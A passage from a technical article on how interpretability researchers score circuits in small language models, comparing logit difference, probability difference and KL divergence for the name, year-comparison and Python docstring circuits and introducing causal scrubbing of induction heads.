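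Wang and colleagues averaged within each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. The table shows what information each replacement value preserves.

| Replacement value | Information that remains |
|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing |
| Average over ordinary prompts from the same template | The sentence structure, the fact that a name comes next and the fact that one name is repeated |
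| Average over three-name prompts from the same template | The sentence structure and the fact that a name comes next |
| Activation on one three-name prompt | The same, along with the three unrelated names |

Miller and colleagues treat the value that replaces an ablated component's output as part of the task, because the circuit has to compute that a name comes next under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. The choice of value should affect KL more than the logit difference, because the signal that a name comes next raises the logits of both names by similar amounts and so mostly cancels in the difference. If zero ablation removed that signal and the circuit's 26 heads did not restore it, much of the probability on the names would move to other tokens and KL would rise, even if the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" stayed the same.

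### The second measurement: 79% and 0.44 nats

Conmy and colleagues needed a known circuit to test an automatic search method, so they rewrote the 26-head circuit as a list of edges. They connected every head in one class to every head in another wherever Wang and colleagues' diagram connects the two classes. They also included all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers, the input and the output. This gave 1,041 edges out of about 33,000. In the 2026 check of PyTorch's KL function, the published circuit has 739 edges, so the list of edges depends on how the circuit is converted.

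The 50 prompts came from a single template, in which Mary gives John a bottle of milk. Edges outside the circuit took their values from the same sentence with three unrelated names. The circuit's average logit difference was 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit differently, so this does not show that it is worse than they thought. Conmy and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole heads, used activations from individual prompts instead of averages, did not separate token positions and used one template instead of fifteen. The model's own logit difference was also higher on their template, 4.11 compared with 3.56.

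The 79% can be read as a share because its baseline should be close to zero. With every edge ablated, the model would output its prediction for the three-name prompt, which contains neither Mary nor John. Since the right and wrong names are chosen at random, the model should favour neither on average.

The KL divergence of 0.44 nats on the same prompts seems to come mostly from changes other than the fall in logit difference from 4.11 to 3.24. If every prompt had these average logit differences, the fall would produce a KL of only 0.008 nats within the pair of names, less than 2% of the total. By the chain rule, the rest would have to come from a change in the names' combined probability or in how the probability is divided among the other tokens. The names' share could be larger because prompts vary. For example, the within-pair KL would be 0.61 nats on a prompt where the model's logit difference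 was 4.11 and the circuit had no preference between the names. Conmy and colleagues do not break down the 0.44 nats, so its actual make-up is unknown.

Suppose the full model gives the two names a combined probability of 50%, as it does on average across Wang and colleagues' prompts. If the circuit changed only this combined probability, a KL of 0.44 would mean that the probability had fallen to 12% or risen to 88%. A change that large would matter a great deal to anyone trying to explain what the model writes next.

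The KL may come partly from the replacement activations. These come from prompts about other people, so they may raise the logits of names such as "Alice" or "Charlie". That would take probability away from "Mary" and "John" without necessarily changing the difference between their logits.

### Can 0.44 nats be read as a share?

Converting the 0.44 into a percentage explained requires the KL for the fully ablated model, which is the average KL between the model's prediction for the original prompt and its prediction for the corresponding three-name prompt. Conmy and colleagues report the 0.44 without this baseline, so their results don't give a percentage to compare with the 79%.

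The baseline is probably several times larger than 0.44. The full model gives the right name an average probability of 49%, and the name should be very unlikely after a prompt that never mentions it. If its probability fell from 49% to 0.1%, the KL would be at least 2.7 nats, whatever the probabilities of the other tokens.

The closest published figures are in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which measured KL for many circuits on the name task. One of its tests, counterfactual ablation, also replaces activations with those from the same sentence with unrelated names. In this test, random circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average KL of 4.26 nats, while a circuit that the paper's search method had optimised for the test had 0.19. A KL of 0.44 would be much closer to the optimised circuit's KL than to the random circuits' average.

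This comparison is only approximate. Li and Janson's prompts came from several templates instead of one. The 4.26 figure is also not the KL of a fully ablated model, because a random circuit still has some working edges. Dividing 0.44 by 4.26 would give a percentage with no clear meaning.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson mainly propose a new way to choose the value that replaces an activation. They argue that replacing an activation can hurt the output in two ways. It deletes information the rest of the model needed, and it may insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the loss from deletion shows how important the component was.

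They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. If the component's information is missing, the sensible output is 50% for each label, which has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original output. If the component instead carries information from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the KL divergence is infinite, even though the component is equally important in both cases.

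To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage. For a component A, the optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of KL(full model ‖ model with A fixed at a)

where the average runs over the prompts in the task. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the component's mean activation and adjust it by gradient descent.

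In theory, no replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average KL than the best constant. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do better. A random replacement, such as the activation from a randomly chosen prompt, amounts to picking a constant at random, and the average KL over those picks cannot be lower than the KL of the best constant. The argument does not cover three-name prompts matched to the original, because they share most of its words and can pass on information about it.

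Li and Janson first ablated single heads and MLP layers on the name task. For the median component, the KL divergence under optimal ablation was 11% of that under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 89% of that under counterfactual ablation. By their reasoning, most of the apparent damage from zero and mean ablation is due to spoofing.

They then compared circuits. The table shows the KL in nats for random circuits of 400 to 500 edges and for circuits that their search method optimised separately for each type of ablation.

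| Replacement value | Random circuits | Optimised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on another randomly chosen name prompt | 6.53 | 1.78 |
| Mean over the name prompts | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| Activation on the same sentence with unrelated names | 4.26 | 0.19 |
| Optimal constant | 2.72 | 0.18 |

The first row is the worst because the randomly chosen prompt often has a different sentence structure. An activation from a verb's position may then replace one from a name's position, which gives the rest of the model inconsistent signals.

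The type of ablation also changes how good Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit looks. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a KL only 29% lower. With the other three types, optimised circuits with fewer edges had a KL 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson take the smaller gap under optimal constants as evidence for their method, since the hand-made circuit came from a careful study of the mechanism and ought to contain the important parts. That argument assumes the circuit is right, which is one of the things a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

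The random circuits provide a check on whether fitted constants could produce the behaviour by themselves, much as further training would. Even with optimal constants, these circuits had a KL of 2.72, about fifteen times that of the optimised circuit, so the constants alone were far from enough. Li and Janson fitted the constants for this comparison in only 200 training steps instead of the usual 10,000, but in a smaller test, more training did not lower the random circuits' KL by much.

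Optimal ablation also changes the task the circuit has to perform. Every prompt in the set ends where a name is due, so the constants can encode that fact if doing so helps match the model's output, and the circuit then does not need to supply it. But Li and Janson's circuit tests use the same constant at every token position except the first, so the constants cannot encode the structure of a particular sentence, whereas Wang and colleagues' averages within each template do. The constants also depend on the target quantity, and the values that minimise KL need not be those that best preserve the logit difference.

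### How far the score moves under other tests

Miller and colleagues kept the logit difference as the metric but changed other details of the test, including whether it ablates heads or edges. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, so the heads in the circuit could still exchange information along connections outside it. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit, the percentage of the logit difference recovered was substantially higher. When they ablated edges at the specific token positions in the circuit, the median was well over 100%. They find this worrying because this version of the test best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed.

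Removing more of the model can raise the score because some of the removed connections may have been narrowing the logit gap between the names. A KL score would not improve once the circuit's gap exceeded the model's, because widening it further would move the circuit's distribution over the two names further from the model's.

Other choices lowered the score. Activations from individual three-name prompts gave lower scores than averages over many such prompts, although the difference was statistically significant only when whole heads were ablated. Scores were also consistently lower when Miller and colleagues ablated at every token position instead of only the positions the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in their circuit if they had seen scores above 100% or below 0%, and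 might have included different edges.

Scores were also higher when the opening clause named the subject before the indirect object. They rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts used to calculate the averages. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. An average over so few prompts probably still contains traces of particular names, which could explain part of the effect.

Calculating the percentage separately for each prompt also raised the score. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model's logit difference on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

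A KL score is less likely to hide this kind of variation, because KL cannot be negative and so an error on one prompt cannot cancel an error on another. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 1 on the first and 6 on the second. The circuit's average is 3.5, so it recovers 100% of the logit difference, but the KL within the pair of names is 0.21 nats on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second.

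## A circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small

The name task has one right answer and one obvious wrong answer, so a single logit difference can describe it. But a war that began in 1732 could have ended in 1733, 1745 or 1790, and a model that handles dates sensibly should favour all of these over 1720. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) looked for the circuit behind this preference and scored it by the gap in probability between valid and invalid end years. When Conmy and colleagues retested the circuit, it did well on this narrow score and also had a low KL divergence from the full model.

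### The task and the target

Each prompt follows the template "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where "war" can be any of 120 nouns for things that have a duration. GPT-2 splits most years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Some years, including 1700 and those of the twentieth century, are single tokens and would never appear split in ordinary text. Hanna and colleagues therefore used only start years whose first two digits are from 11 to 17 and whose last two are from 02 to 98.

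Their target quantity is the probability difference. For a start year YY,

probability difference = Σ p(y) for y above YY − Σ p(y) for y up to and including YY

where y runs over the two-digit years. It is 1 if the model puts all its probability on valid endings and −1 if it puts all of it on invalid ones. Across 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. Its most probable token was a valid ending every time.

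A model that always answered "99" would also get a high probability difference without comparing any years. To detect this, Hanna and colleagues added a measure called cutoff sharpness, the probability of the year just after YY minus the probability of the year just before YY. GPT-2 small's average cutoff sharpness was 6.0%.

The probability difference is now common for tasks with several acceptable answers. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses the logit difference for tasks where the right and wrong answers are single tokens, and the probability difference for all others.

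### The circuit and its first score

Like Wang and colleagues in their work on names, Hanna and colleagues used path patching. They corrupted the prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, so a component that normally favours years above 32 would favour years above 01 instead. They patched one component at a time and recorded the change in the probability difference.

The circuit has seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11, counting the first layer as 0. The heads attend to the start year and pass it to the last position in the prompt. At that position, MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and MLP 8 works mainly through the other MLPs. MLP 11 raises the logits of roughly the first fifty years after the start year, which makes the model less likely to predict implausibly long wars.

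To test the circuit, the researchers ran its connections on the original prompts and everything else on the 01 prompts. The probability difference was 72.7%. The researchers reported this as 89.5% of the model's performance, although the ratio of the two printed probability differences is 89.0%. Swapping the two sets of prompts gave a probability difference of −36.6%.

This first circuit does not specify how the heads obtain the start year. A fuller version adds MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. Its probability difference was 71.5%, which is 88% of the model's. Cutoff sharpness was 8% for the first circuit and 10.5% for the fuller one, compared with 6.0% for the model, so both circuits are too sharp if the aim is to reproduce the model.

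The circuit also works on some related prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance when the sentence read "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a prompt about price ranges. On a list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% when the researchers added one more MLP and two heads. GPT-2 small also uses the circuit on prompts where the circuit gives the wrong answer. When a sentence gives the end year and the model has to complete the start year, the model still predicts a later year. A faithful circuit has to reproduce that mistake on these prompts.

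### The second measurement: 72% and 0.078 nats

Conmy and colleagues rewrote the circuit as 262 edges and tested it on 100 of the original prompts. Under Hanna and colleagues' account, connections to the heads' queries, which determine where a head attends, would have made up more than half of the circuit, so Conmy and colleagues kept only those from the early MLPs. On the test prompts, the probability difference was 72% for their circuit and 84% for the full model, so the circuit recovered 86% of the full model's difference. Its KL divergence from the full model was 0.078 nats.

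The percentage is not far above the 79% they measured for the name circuit, but the KL divergence is less than a fifth of that circuit's 0.44 nats.

A separate test gave almost the same value. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the KL for a million pairs of original and corrupted prompts. When each pair shared an event and century, the year circuit had a mean KL of 0.08 nats and a maximum of 0.60. The name circuit's mean was 0.59.

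Comparing the 0.078 with a rough baseline gives a percentage. Suppose the full model spreads its probability evenly over the valid years. With everything ablated, it would respond to the 01 prompt, spreading its probability evenly over the 98 years from 02 to 99. For a start year of 32, which has 67 valid endings, the KL would be ln(98 / 67) = 0.38 nats. Averaged over start years from 02 to 98, it would be 0.98 nats, so the circuit would explain 92% of the baseline KL (1 − 0.078 / 0.98).

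Under the same assumption, the fully ablated model's probability difference averages zero, so the 86% needs no correction. But GPT-2 small favours the fifteen to twenty years after the start year, so the ablated model would favour years soon after 01, most of which are invalid for a later start year. Its probability difference would probably be negative and its KL above 0.98, which would raise both percentages. If that difference were −36.6%, as in the reverse test, the 86% would become 90%.

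### Why the two scores can agree

The probability difference limits how much probability the model can give to tokens other than two-digit years. If the valid years have total probability A, the invalid years have total probability B, and A − B is 0.84, then A is at least 0.84, so all other tokens share at most 16%. By the same argument, the circuit's difference of 72% leaves at most 28% for them. These limits hold for averages over prompts, so the other tokens can have a larger share on a single prompt.

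A logit difference does not limit the two names' combined probability, so changes in that probability may account for much of the name circuit's KL divergence.

The fall in the probability difference from 84% to 72% accounts for at least a fifth of the KL of 0.078 nats, whereas the corresponding estimate for names was less than 2%. The smallest KL compatible with the two averages is 0.017 nats, which occurs if no probability lies outside the valid and invalid years, so that A falls from 0.92 to 0.86. If the invalid years had no probability and the lost 12 points all went to other tokens, the KL would be 0.040 nats.

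The corrupted prompts probably help too. A prompt about 1701 favours years from 02 upwards, all of which belong to one of the two answer sets. Replacement activations from it can lower the probability difference by moving probability from valid to invalid years, but they are unlikely to favour tokens outside both sets, whereas the three-name prompts may move probability to names outside the pair.

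The circuit's low KL depends on the corrupted prompt matching the original in event and century. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired original prompts with corrupted ones about any event and century, the mean KL rose from 0.08 to 2.09 nats. The corrupted start years still ended in 01, so the increase must come from the change of event or century. The original test kept both fixed, so the circuit did not have to supply them.

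### Matching the target with the wrong years

A high probability difference does not guarantee a low KL, because it does not determine how the probability is spread within each set. The table gives invented probabilities for the prompt about a war that began in 1732.

| Next token | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 34 to 52 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 53 to 99 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 00 to 32 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
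| all other tokens | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Both columns have a probability difference of 0.84, so the circuit recovers 100% of it. The cutoff sharpness is also the same if both spread probability over the invalid years in the same way. But the full model puts most of its probability on a war of at most twenty years, while the circuit puts most of its probability on a longer one, so the KL divergence is at least 0.68 × ln 9.5, or 1.53 nats. If the war ended in 1745, replacing the model with the circuit would raise the loss by about 2.25 nats.

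The combined probability of the two sets can also change without affecting the probability difference. Suppose the valid years, the invalid years and all other tokens have probabilities of 0.85, 0.01 and 0.14 in the full model and 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 in the circuit. The probability difference is 0.84 in both cases, and the KL is 0.11 nats even if probability is distributed identically within each set. The limit on probability outside the two sets keeps this error fairly small here, but it does not limit the error in the table.

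The real circuit shows a milder version of the error in the table. The highest KL that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found with matching prompts, 0.60 nats, was for a sentence about sanctions that began in 1520. The full model's three most probable endings were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, so moving probability between the two groups would not change the probability difference. The circuit seems to have captured the comparison with the start year but lost some of the model's preference for round numbers. Its greater sharpness in Hanna and colleagues' test also suggests that it favours the years immediately after the start.

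On average, the circuit makes only a small error in how it spreads probability within the groups. The fall in the probability difference accounts for at least 0.017 of the 0.078 nats of KL divergence, so differences within the groups account for at most about 0.06. The probability difference doesn't measure differences within the groups, so the KL divergence adds evidence that the circuit reproduces more than the comparison it was built to explain.

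### How a probability difference differs from a logit difference

A probability difference cannot exceed 1, whereas a logit difference has no upper limit. Since the full model's probability difference is 84%, a circuit can recover at most 119% of it.

Unlike a logit difference, the probability difference also depends on the normaliser. When the logit of "the" rises from 3 to 8 in the four-token toy example, the difference between the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" falls from 0.61 to 0.02. To score well on probability difference, a circuit therefore has to make an answer of the right kind likely, as well as favour the correct one.

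However, changes among unlikely tokens barely affect the score. In the earlier example of the improbable rival, the circuit that recovered 67% of the logit difference would recover 99% of the probability difference. In the year task, a circuit could make every invalid year several times as probable with only a small drop in score, if those years were very unlikely to begin with.

A researcher could measure such changes with log(A / B), which extends the logit difference to sets of tokens. The published averages and the 86% are compatible with different values of this log ratio. If no probability lay outside the two sets, the model's A and B would be 0.92 and 0.08 and the circuit's 0.86 and 0.14, so the circuit would recover 74% of the model's log ratio. If B were instead 0.01 for both, the circuit would recover 97%.

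Log probabilities have the opposite weakness, since they barely change as the probability approaches 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2, notes that a rise from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log probability by only 0.01 nats. The paper uses the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which rise from 4.6 to 13.8 in this case and so reflect changes in probability near both 0 and 1.

Probabilities change little near zero, so they can also hide components that work against the right answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda tested this on the name task by patching single heads. With corrupted prompts that swapped the names, they found one of the two negative name movers using the probability of the right answer, and both using the logit difference or KL.

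*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) uses an even simpler target for the year task. It counts only the probability of the valid years, so losing probability to invalid years or to unrelated tokens lowers the score equally. The study compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. DistilGPT-2 kept 87.7% of GPT-2's performance on the year task, but its perplexity, the exponential of its average next-token loss, was 52% higher, or about 0.42 nats of extra loss per token. The study measured perplexity on ordinary text and the year score on year prompts, so the difference between the two results reflects the choice of text as well as the target.

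## A circuit for completing Python docstrings

Like the name task, completing a Python docstring has one right answer, but it has a dozen or so plausible wrong ones. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) describes a circuit of eight attention heads that picked the right word on 42% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. When Conmy and colleagues retested the circuit with logit difference and KL, its average logit difference was negative, meaning that on average it favoured a wrong word.

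### The task

A docstring is the description that a programmer writes under the first line of a Python function. In one common style, each argument of the function gets its own line, starting with ":param", in the same order as in the definition. This invented prompt has the format that Heimersheim and Janiak used:

```
def update(self, path, owner, colour, width, limit, label):
    """garden winter table

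    :param colour: river stone
    :param width: paper cloud
    :param
```

The next token should be "limit", because the last complete line describes "width" and "limit" follows "width" in the definition. The argument names are random words, so their meanings do not help predict the next one.

The docstring omits "path" and "owner" so that the model can't find the answer by counting lines or by taking the first unused name, as it could on an ordinary docstring. These extra arguments also make the task harder, and the model's success rate fell from about 75% to 56%.

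The model has four layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Neel Nanda trained it on about 22 billion tokens, of which roughly 4 billion were Python code. Heimersheim and Janiak chose the task by searching for code that this model completed much better than a similar three-layer model did.

### How the circuit finds the name

Researchers number heads by layer and position, starting from 0, so head 1.4 is in the second layer. In the example, the circuit works as follows:

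1. At the final ":param", head 1.4 attends to "width" in the line above and copies information about it to the end of the prompt.
2. In the definition, the same head copies information about "width" to the comma after it. Head 2.0 then passes this information on to the next argument, "limit".
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the information from the docstring to find the argument that carries the matching information, and copy the name they find there to the output.

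Four more heads support these steps. Head 0.5 mostly transforms the representation of each word for later heads to use, and head 1.2 makes heads 3.0 and 3.6 less likely to copy a name from the docstring. Heads 0.2 and 0.4 help head 1.4 find the latest docstring line.

Heimersheim and Janiak traced this route by patching in activations from prompts that changed some of the names but kept the docstring's layout and the word "param". Patching did not reveal heads 0.2 and 0.4 because they mostly carry information that stays the same in all of these prompts, so the researchers added them after other checks. Conmy and colleagues later left both heads out of their edge-by-edge version of the circuit because the heads make no difference on this set of prompts.

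### A logit difference with many wrong answers

Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to know how the model chooses among the names, and did not study how it knows that a name comes next. They therefore used

logit difference = z(right name) − max z(w), where w runs over the wrong names.

The wrong names are the other arguments in the prompt plus the names from the corrupted prompts. Miller and colleagues give an example with 13 wrong names. The researchers recomputed the maximum after every intervention, so the highest-scoring wrong name could change.

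The score is positive only if the right name has a higher logit than every wrong name on the list. The full model averaged 0.5 over 50 prompts, far below the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on the name task. A narrow margin is expected, because heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to all the argument names and only about twice as strongly to the right one.

Taking a maximum also lowers the score a circuit gets by chance. Suppose the logits of the right name and 13 wrong names vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 13 wrong names' logits is usually well above average, so the logit difference averages −1.67. On the name task, the same random variation would give an average of 0.

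### How often the circuit picks the right name

For their final test, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the outputs of all other heads with activations from other prompts. They then counted how often the remaining heads picked the right name.

| Working heads | Right name picked |
|---|---|
| Eight-head circuit | 42% |
| Eight heads plus head 1.0 | 48% |
| Eight heads plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
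| Full model without heads 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

Chance is 17%, or one in six, because the definition has six arguments besides "self". The eight heads reach 75% of the model's success rate, or 64% after subtracting chance from both. Heimersheim and Janiak describe the recovery more modestly, as up to half of the model's performance.

The eleven-head circuit slightly outperforms the full model, and removing two heads from the full model improves it by 16 points. A circuit could therefore come close to the model's success rate by leaving out some heads that help and others that hurt, so a similar success rate is weak evidence that the circuit works as the model does.

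The circuit and the model may also succeed on different prompts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) tested both sets of heads with mean ablation, using only prompts that the full model gets right. The eight heads were right on 54% of these prompts and the eleven heads on 66%. If the 66% also held in the original test, the eleven heads and the model would both be right on about 37% of all prompts, and the other 21 points of the circuit's 58% would come from prompts that the model gets wrong. These are rough estimates because the two tests use different ablations.

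### The second measurement: five subgraphs

Conmy and colleagues used corrupted prompts with random names in both the definition and the docstring, and ablated edges instead of whole heads. They scored one version of the hand-made circuit that keeps the eight heads with all their connections, and another that keeps only the 37 edges that Heimersheim and Janiak thought most important but had no software to test. According to *Docstring official*, in the documentation of Miller and colleagues' auto_circuit library, Heimersheim chose these edges himself, so a misreading of the original account is unlikely to explain a low score.

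The other three subgraphs came from a search algorithm that deletes an edge if removing it worsens a chosen score by less than a threshold. A lower threshold keeps more edges. The last column gives each subgraph's logit difference as a fraction of the full model's, which Conmy and colleagues do not report.

| Subgraph | Edges | KL (nats) | Mean logit difference | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
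| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 | 100% |
| Search on KL, fine threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 121% |
| Search on logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 67% |
| Eight hand-picked heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 | −129% |
| Hand-specified edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −333% |
| Search on KL, coarse threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 | −354% |

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* uses Miller and colleagues' library and reports 1,281 edges for the model. The difference of 96 matches three internal connections for each of the 32 heads, which the library does not count.

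The eight heads have an average logit difference of −0.62 even though they pick the right name 42% of the time in the original test. This is possible because the success rate ignores the size of the margin between the right name's logit and its strongest rival's, which the logit difference averages. For example, if the right name's logit were 1 above its strongest rival's on four prompts out of ten and 1.7 below on the other six, the success rate would be 40% and the average logit difference −0.62. The full model is wrong on 44% of prompts, so its average of 0.48 also includes positive and negative margins that partly cancel.

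The 37 hand-specified edges and the 34 edges from the coarse search form very similar circuits. The search found five of the eight hand-picked heads and added head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had included only in their larger circuit. Conmy and colleagues consider this a close match to the manual interpretation. But both circuits do poorly at predicting the right name. A logit difference of −1.6 means that the right name is typically a fifth as probable as the strongest wrong one, while in the full model it is 1.6 times as probable. The search seems to have found the main parts of the mechanism, but not enough of the rest of the model for them to work.

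### Which score makes the circuit look worse

On the name task, the logit difference made the circuit look better than the KL did, with 79% of it recovered and a KL of 0.44 nats. On the docstring task, the logit difference makes the hand-made circuits look worse, because it shows that they no longer give the right answer a higher logit than the wrong ones, and the KL shows only that their predictions have moved away from the model's.

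The second row of the table shows the opposite. The 258-edge circuit recovers 121% of the logit difference, but its KL of 0.33 nats shows that its predictions still differ from the model's. As on the name task, the ablation may have removed connections that were reducing the logit difference. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), whose test tasks also include docstrings, explains scores above 100% in the same way. Head 2.2 is a candidate source of such connections, since Heimersheim and Janiak found that patching it improved the model's performance. A circuit can therefore look better or worse on the logit difference than on KL even within one task.

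The choice of rivals probably explains much of the harsh result. On the docstring task, names that leak in from the corrupted prompts count as rivals, so a leak directly lowers the logit difference. Leaked names would not count as rivals on the name task. In their worst-case tests, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found this leak in the docstring circuit. When the prompt supplying the replacement activations had an argument called "file", the circuit predicted "file", although that word was not in the original prompt.

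### Why −333% has no useful meaning

Dividing by 0.48 exaggerates every difference. The hand-specified edges fall short of the model by 2.08 logits and the name circuit by 0.87, but the percentages are −333% and 79%. The docstring percentage also depends heavily on the sample of prompts. If another sample had given the full model an average of 0.38 or 0.58, the −333% would have become −421% or −276%, whereas the same change of 0.1 on the name task would move the 79% only to 81% or 77%. A slightly negative average for the docstring model would have reversed the ranking of the circuits.

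The zero point is wrong as well. With every edge ablated, the model would complete the corrupted prompt, so it should favour one of that prompt's names over the right answer, which does not appear there. The baseline logit difference should therefore be well below zero. Conmy and colleagues do not report it. Under the formula from Mueller and colleagues, the hand-specified edges would recover (−1.6 + 2) / (0.48 + 2), or 16%, with a baseline of −2, and 75% with a baseline of −8.

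A negative percentage also means different things under the two formulas. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses baseline-corrected scores, where a negative value means that a circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. Under the plain ratio, −333% means only that the strongest wrong name has a higher logit than the right one on average, and the gap would probably be wider in the fully ablated model.

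The KL column also lacks a baseline. If ablating everything gave a KL of 2 nats, the hand-specified edges would explain 45% of it, and if it gave 5 nats, they would explain 78%. Depending on the two missing baselines, the two metrics could give this circuit nearly the same score or scores more than 60 percentage points apart.

### The same order on both metrics

Both metrics rank the five subgraphs in the same order, from the 258-edge circuit down to the 34-edge one. Ranking the logit differences by their distance from the model's 0.48 gives the same order, and is the fairer comparison with KL because it counts overshooting as an error. Size alone does not explain this order, since the eight hand-picked heads have the most edges but rank third.

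The missing baselines do not affect this result. Subtracting a baseline and dividing by the difference between it and the full model's score does not change the order of the circuits on a single task. Researchers can therefore compare these circuits with one another, but without the baselines they cannot tell what share of the behaviour each explains.

One reason for the agreement may be that the full model is nearly undecided, so a sizeable change in logit difference also produces a sizeable KL. On the name task, the circuit's fall of 0.87 in logit difference gave a KL of only 0.008 nats within the pair of names. The same fall from a starting point of 0.48 gives 0.093 nats, more than eleven times as much.

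Five subgraphs are a small sample, and two of them are nearly tied on both metrics. The subgraphs also range from poor to fairly good, so the agreement between the metrics would be less informative for choosing between two good circuits with different kinds of error.

### Changing the test again

Miller and colleagues retested the circuit, measuring the share of right answers and the probability of the right answer. In their forum post, they take the original result to be 58%, against 56% for the full model, so they regard the eleven-head version as the finished circuit. The library also includes the three extra heads when it reproduces the original test.

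Their main result is that, when they ablated edges, the circuit scored significantly better with mean activations than with activations from individual corrupted prompts. They conclude that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit much less after an edge-level test with individual activations, and more after one with means. The difference could arise because, as on the name task, an average over many prompts contains little of any one name, such as "file".

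Conmy and colleagues repeated their search on the logit difference at the same threshold, but used zeros as the replacement values (zero ablation). The resulting circuit had 177 edges, a KL of 3.35 nats and a logit difference of −2.895. It was worse on both metrics than every subgraph in the table, although it had more edges than three of them. Zeros also remove the docstring's layout, so the circuit has to supply it.

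Scores also fell when Miller and colleagues kept each part of the circuit active only at the token positions where Heimersheim and Janiak describe it as working. They take this to mean that the circuit does significant computation at other positions. Part of the fall could come from the choice of positions, since the original post does not specify all of them. The library's documentation describes the chosen positions as one reader's interpretation, which Heimersheim later endorsed as reasonable.

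The probability of the right answer varied widely between prompts, as the logit difference recovered did on the name task. The average of 0.48 and the circuits' averages therefore describe few prompts well. Conmy and colleagues also report only the mean KL, so their table doesn't show whether a circuit is slightly wrong on most prompts or badly wrong on a few.

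## Induction heads scored by next-token loss on real text

Researchers tested the circuits for names, years and docstrings on prompts they had written for the purpose. Ordinary text has no designated wrong answer, so there is no obvious logit difference to measure, but every token has a next-token loss. Redwood Research's 2022 series of posts, *Causal Scrubbing*, used this loss to score an explanation of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. The textbook explanation recovered 35% of a loss gap of only 0.053, and a more detailed one recovered 89% of that gap. The size of the gap depended on the researchers' choice of text and baseline.

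### What an induction head does

GPT-2's tokeniser splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a story has already mentioned Mr. Dursley and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", the best guess for the next token is "ley", because "ley" came after "urs" last time. Induction is the general rule of predicting B after A when B followed A earlier in the text.

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position up to it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position. The head then copies information, called the value, from the positions with the most weight.

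Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, credit the textbook explanation of induction to Elhage and colleagues (2021). It involves two heads in different layers:

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and records that this position comes after "urs".
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer forms a query for "urs". The query matches the key at "ley", which contains the record from step 1.
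3. The induction head copies "ley" from that position and raises its logit.

Redwood Research studied this mechanism in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The researchers identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head by looking at which tokens each head attended to.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing treats an explanation as a claim about which activations a researcher could swap for activations from other texts without changing the model's behaviour. The test has three steps:

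1. Rewrite the network as separate paths, each with its own copy of the input, so that a head can receive the real text along one path and a different text along another.
2. Resample every activation that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, replacing it with the activation from a run on a randomly chosen text.
3. Measure the average loss on the actual next tokens of the real text.

If the hypothesis is right, replacing the activations should not change the loss. A hypothesis can also state that only one feature of an activation matters, and the replacement then comes from a text that shares that feature. For induction, the researchers took all the replacement activations for each text from a single other text, which made comparisons between hypotheses less noisy.

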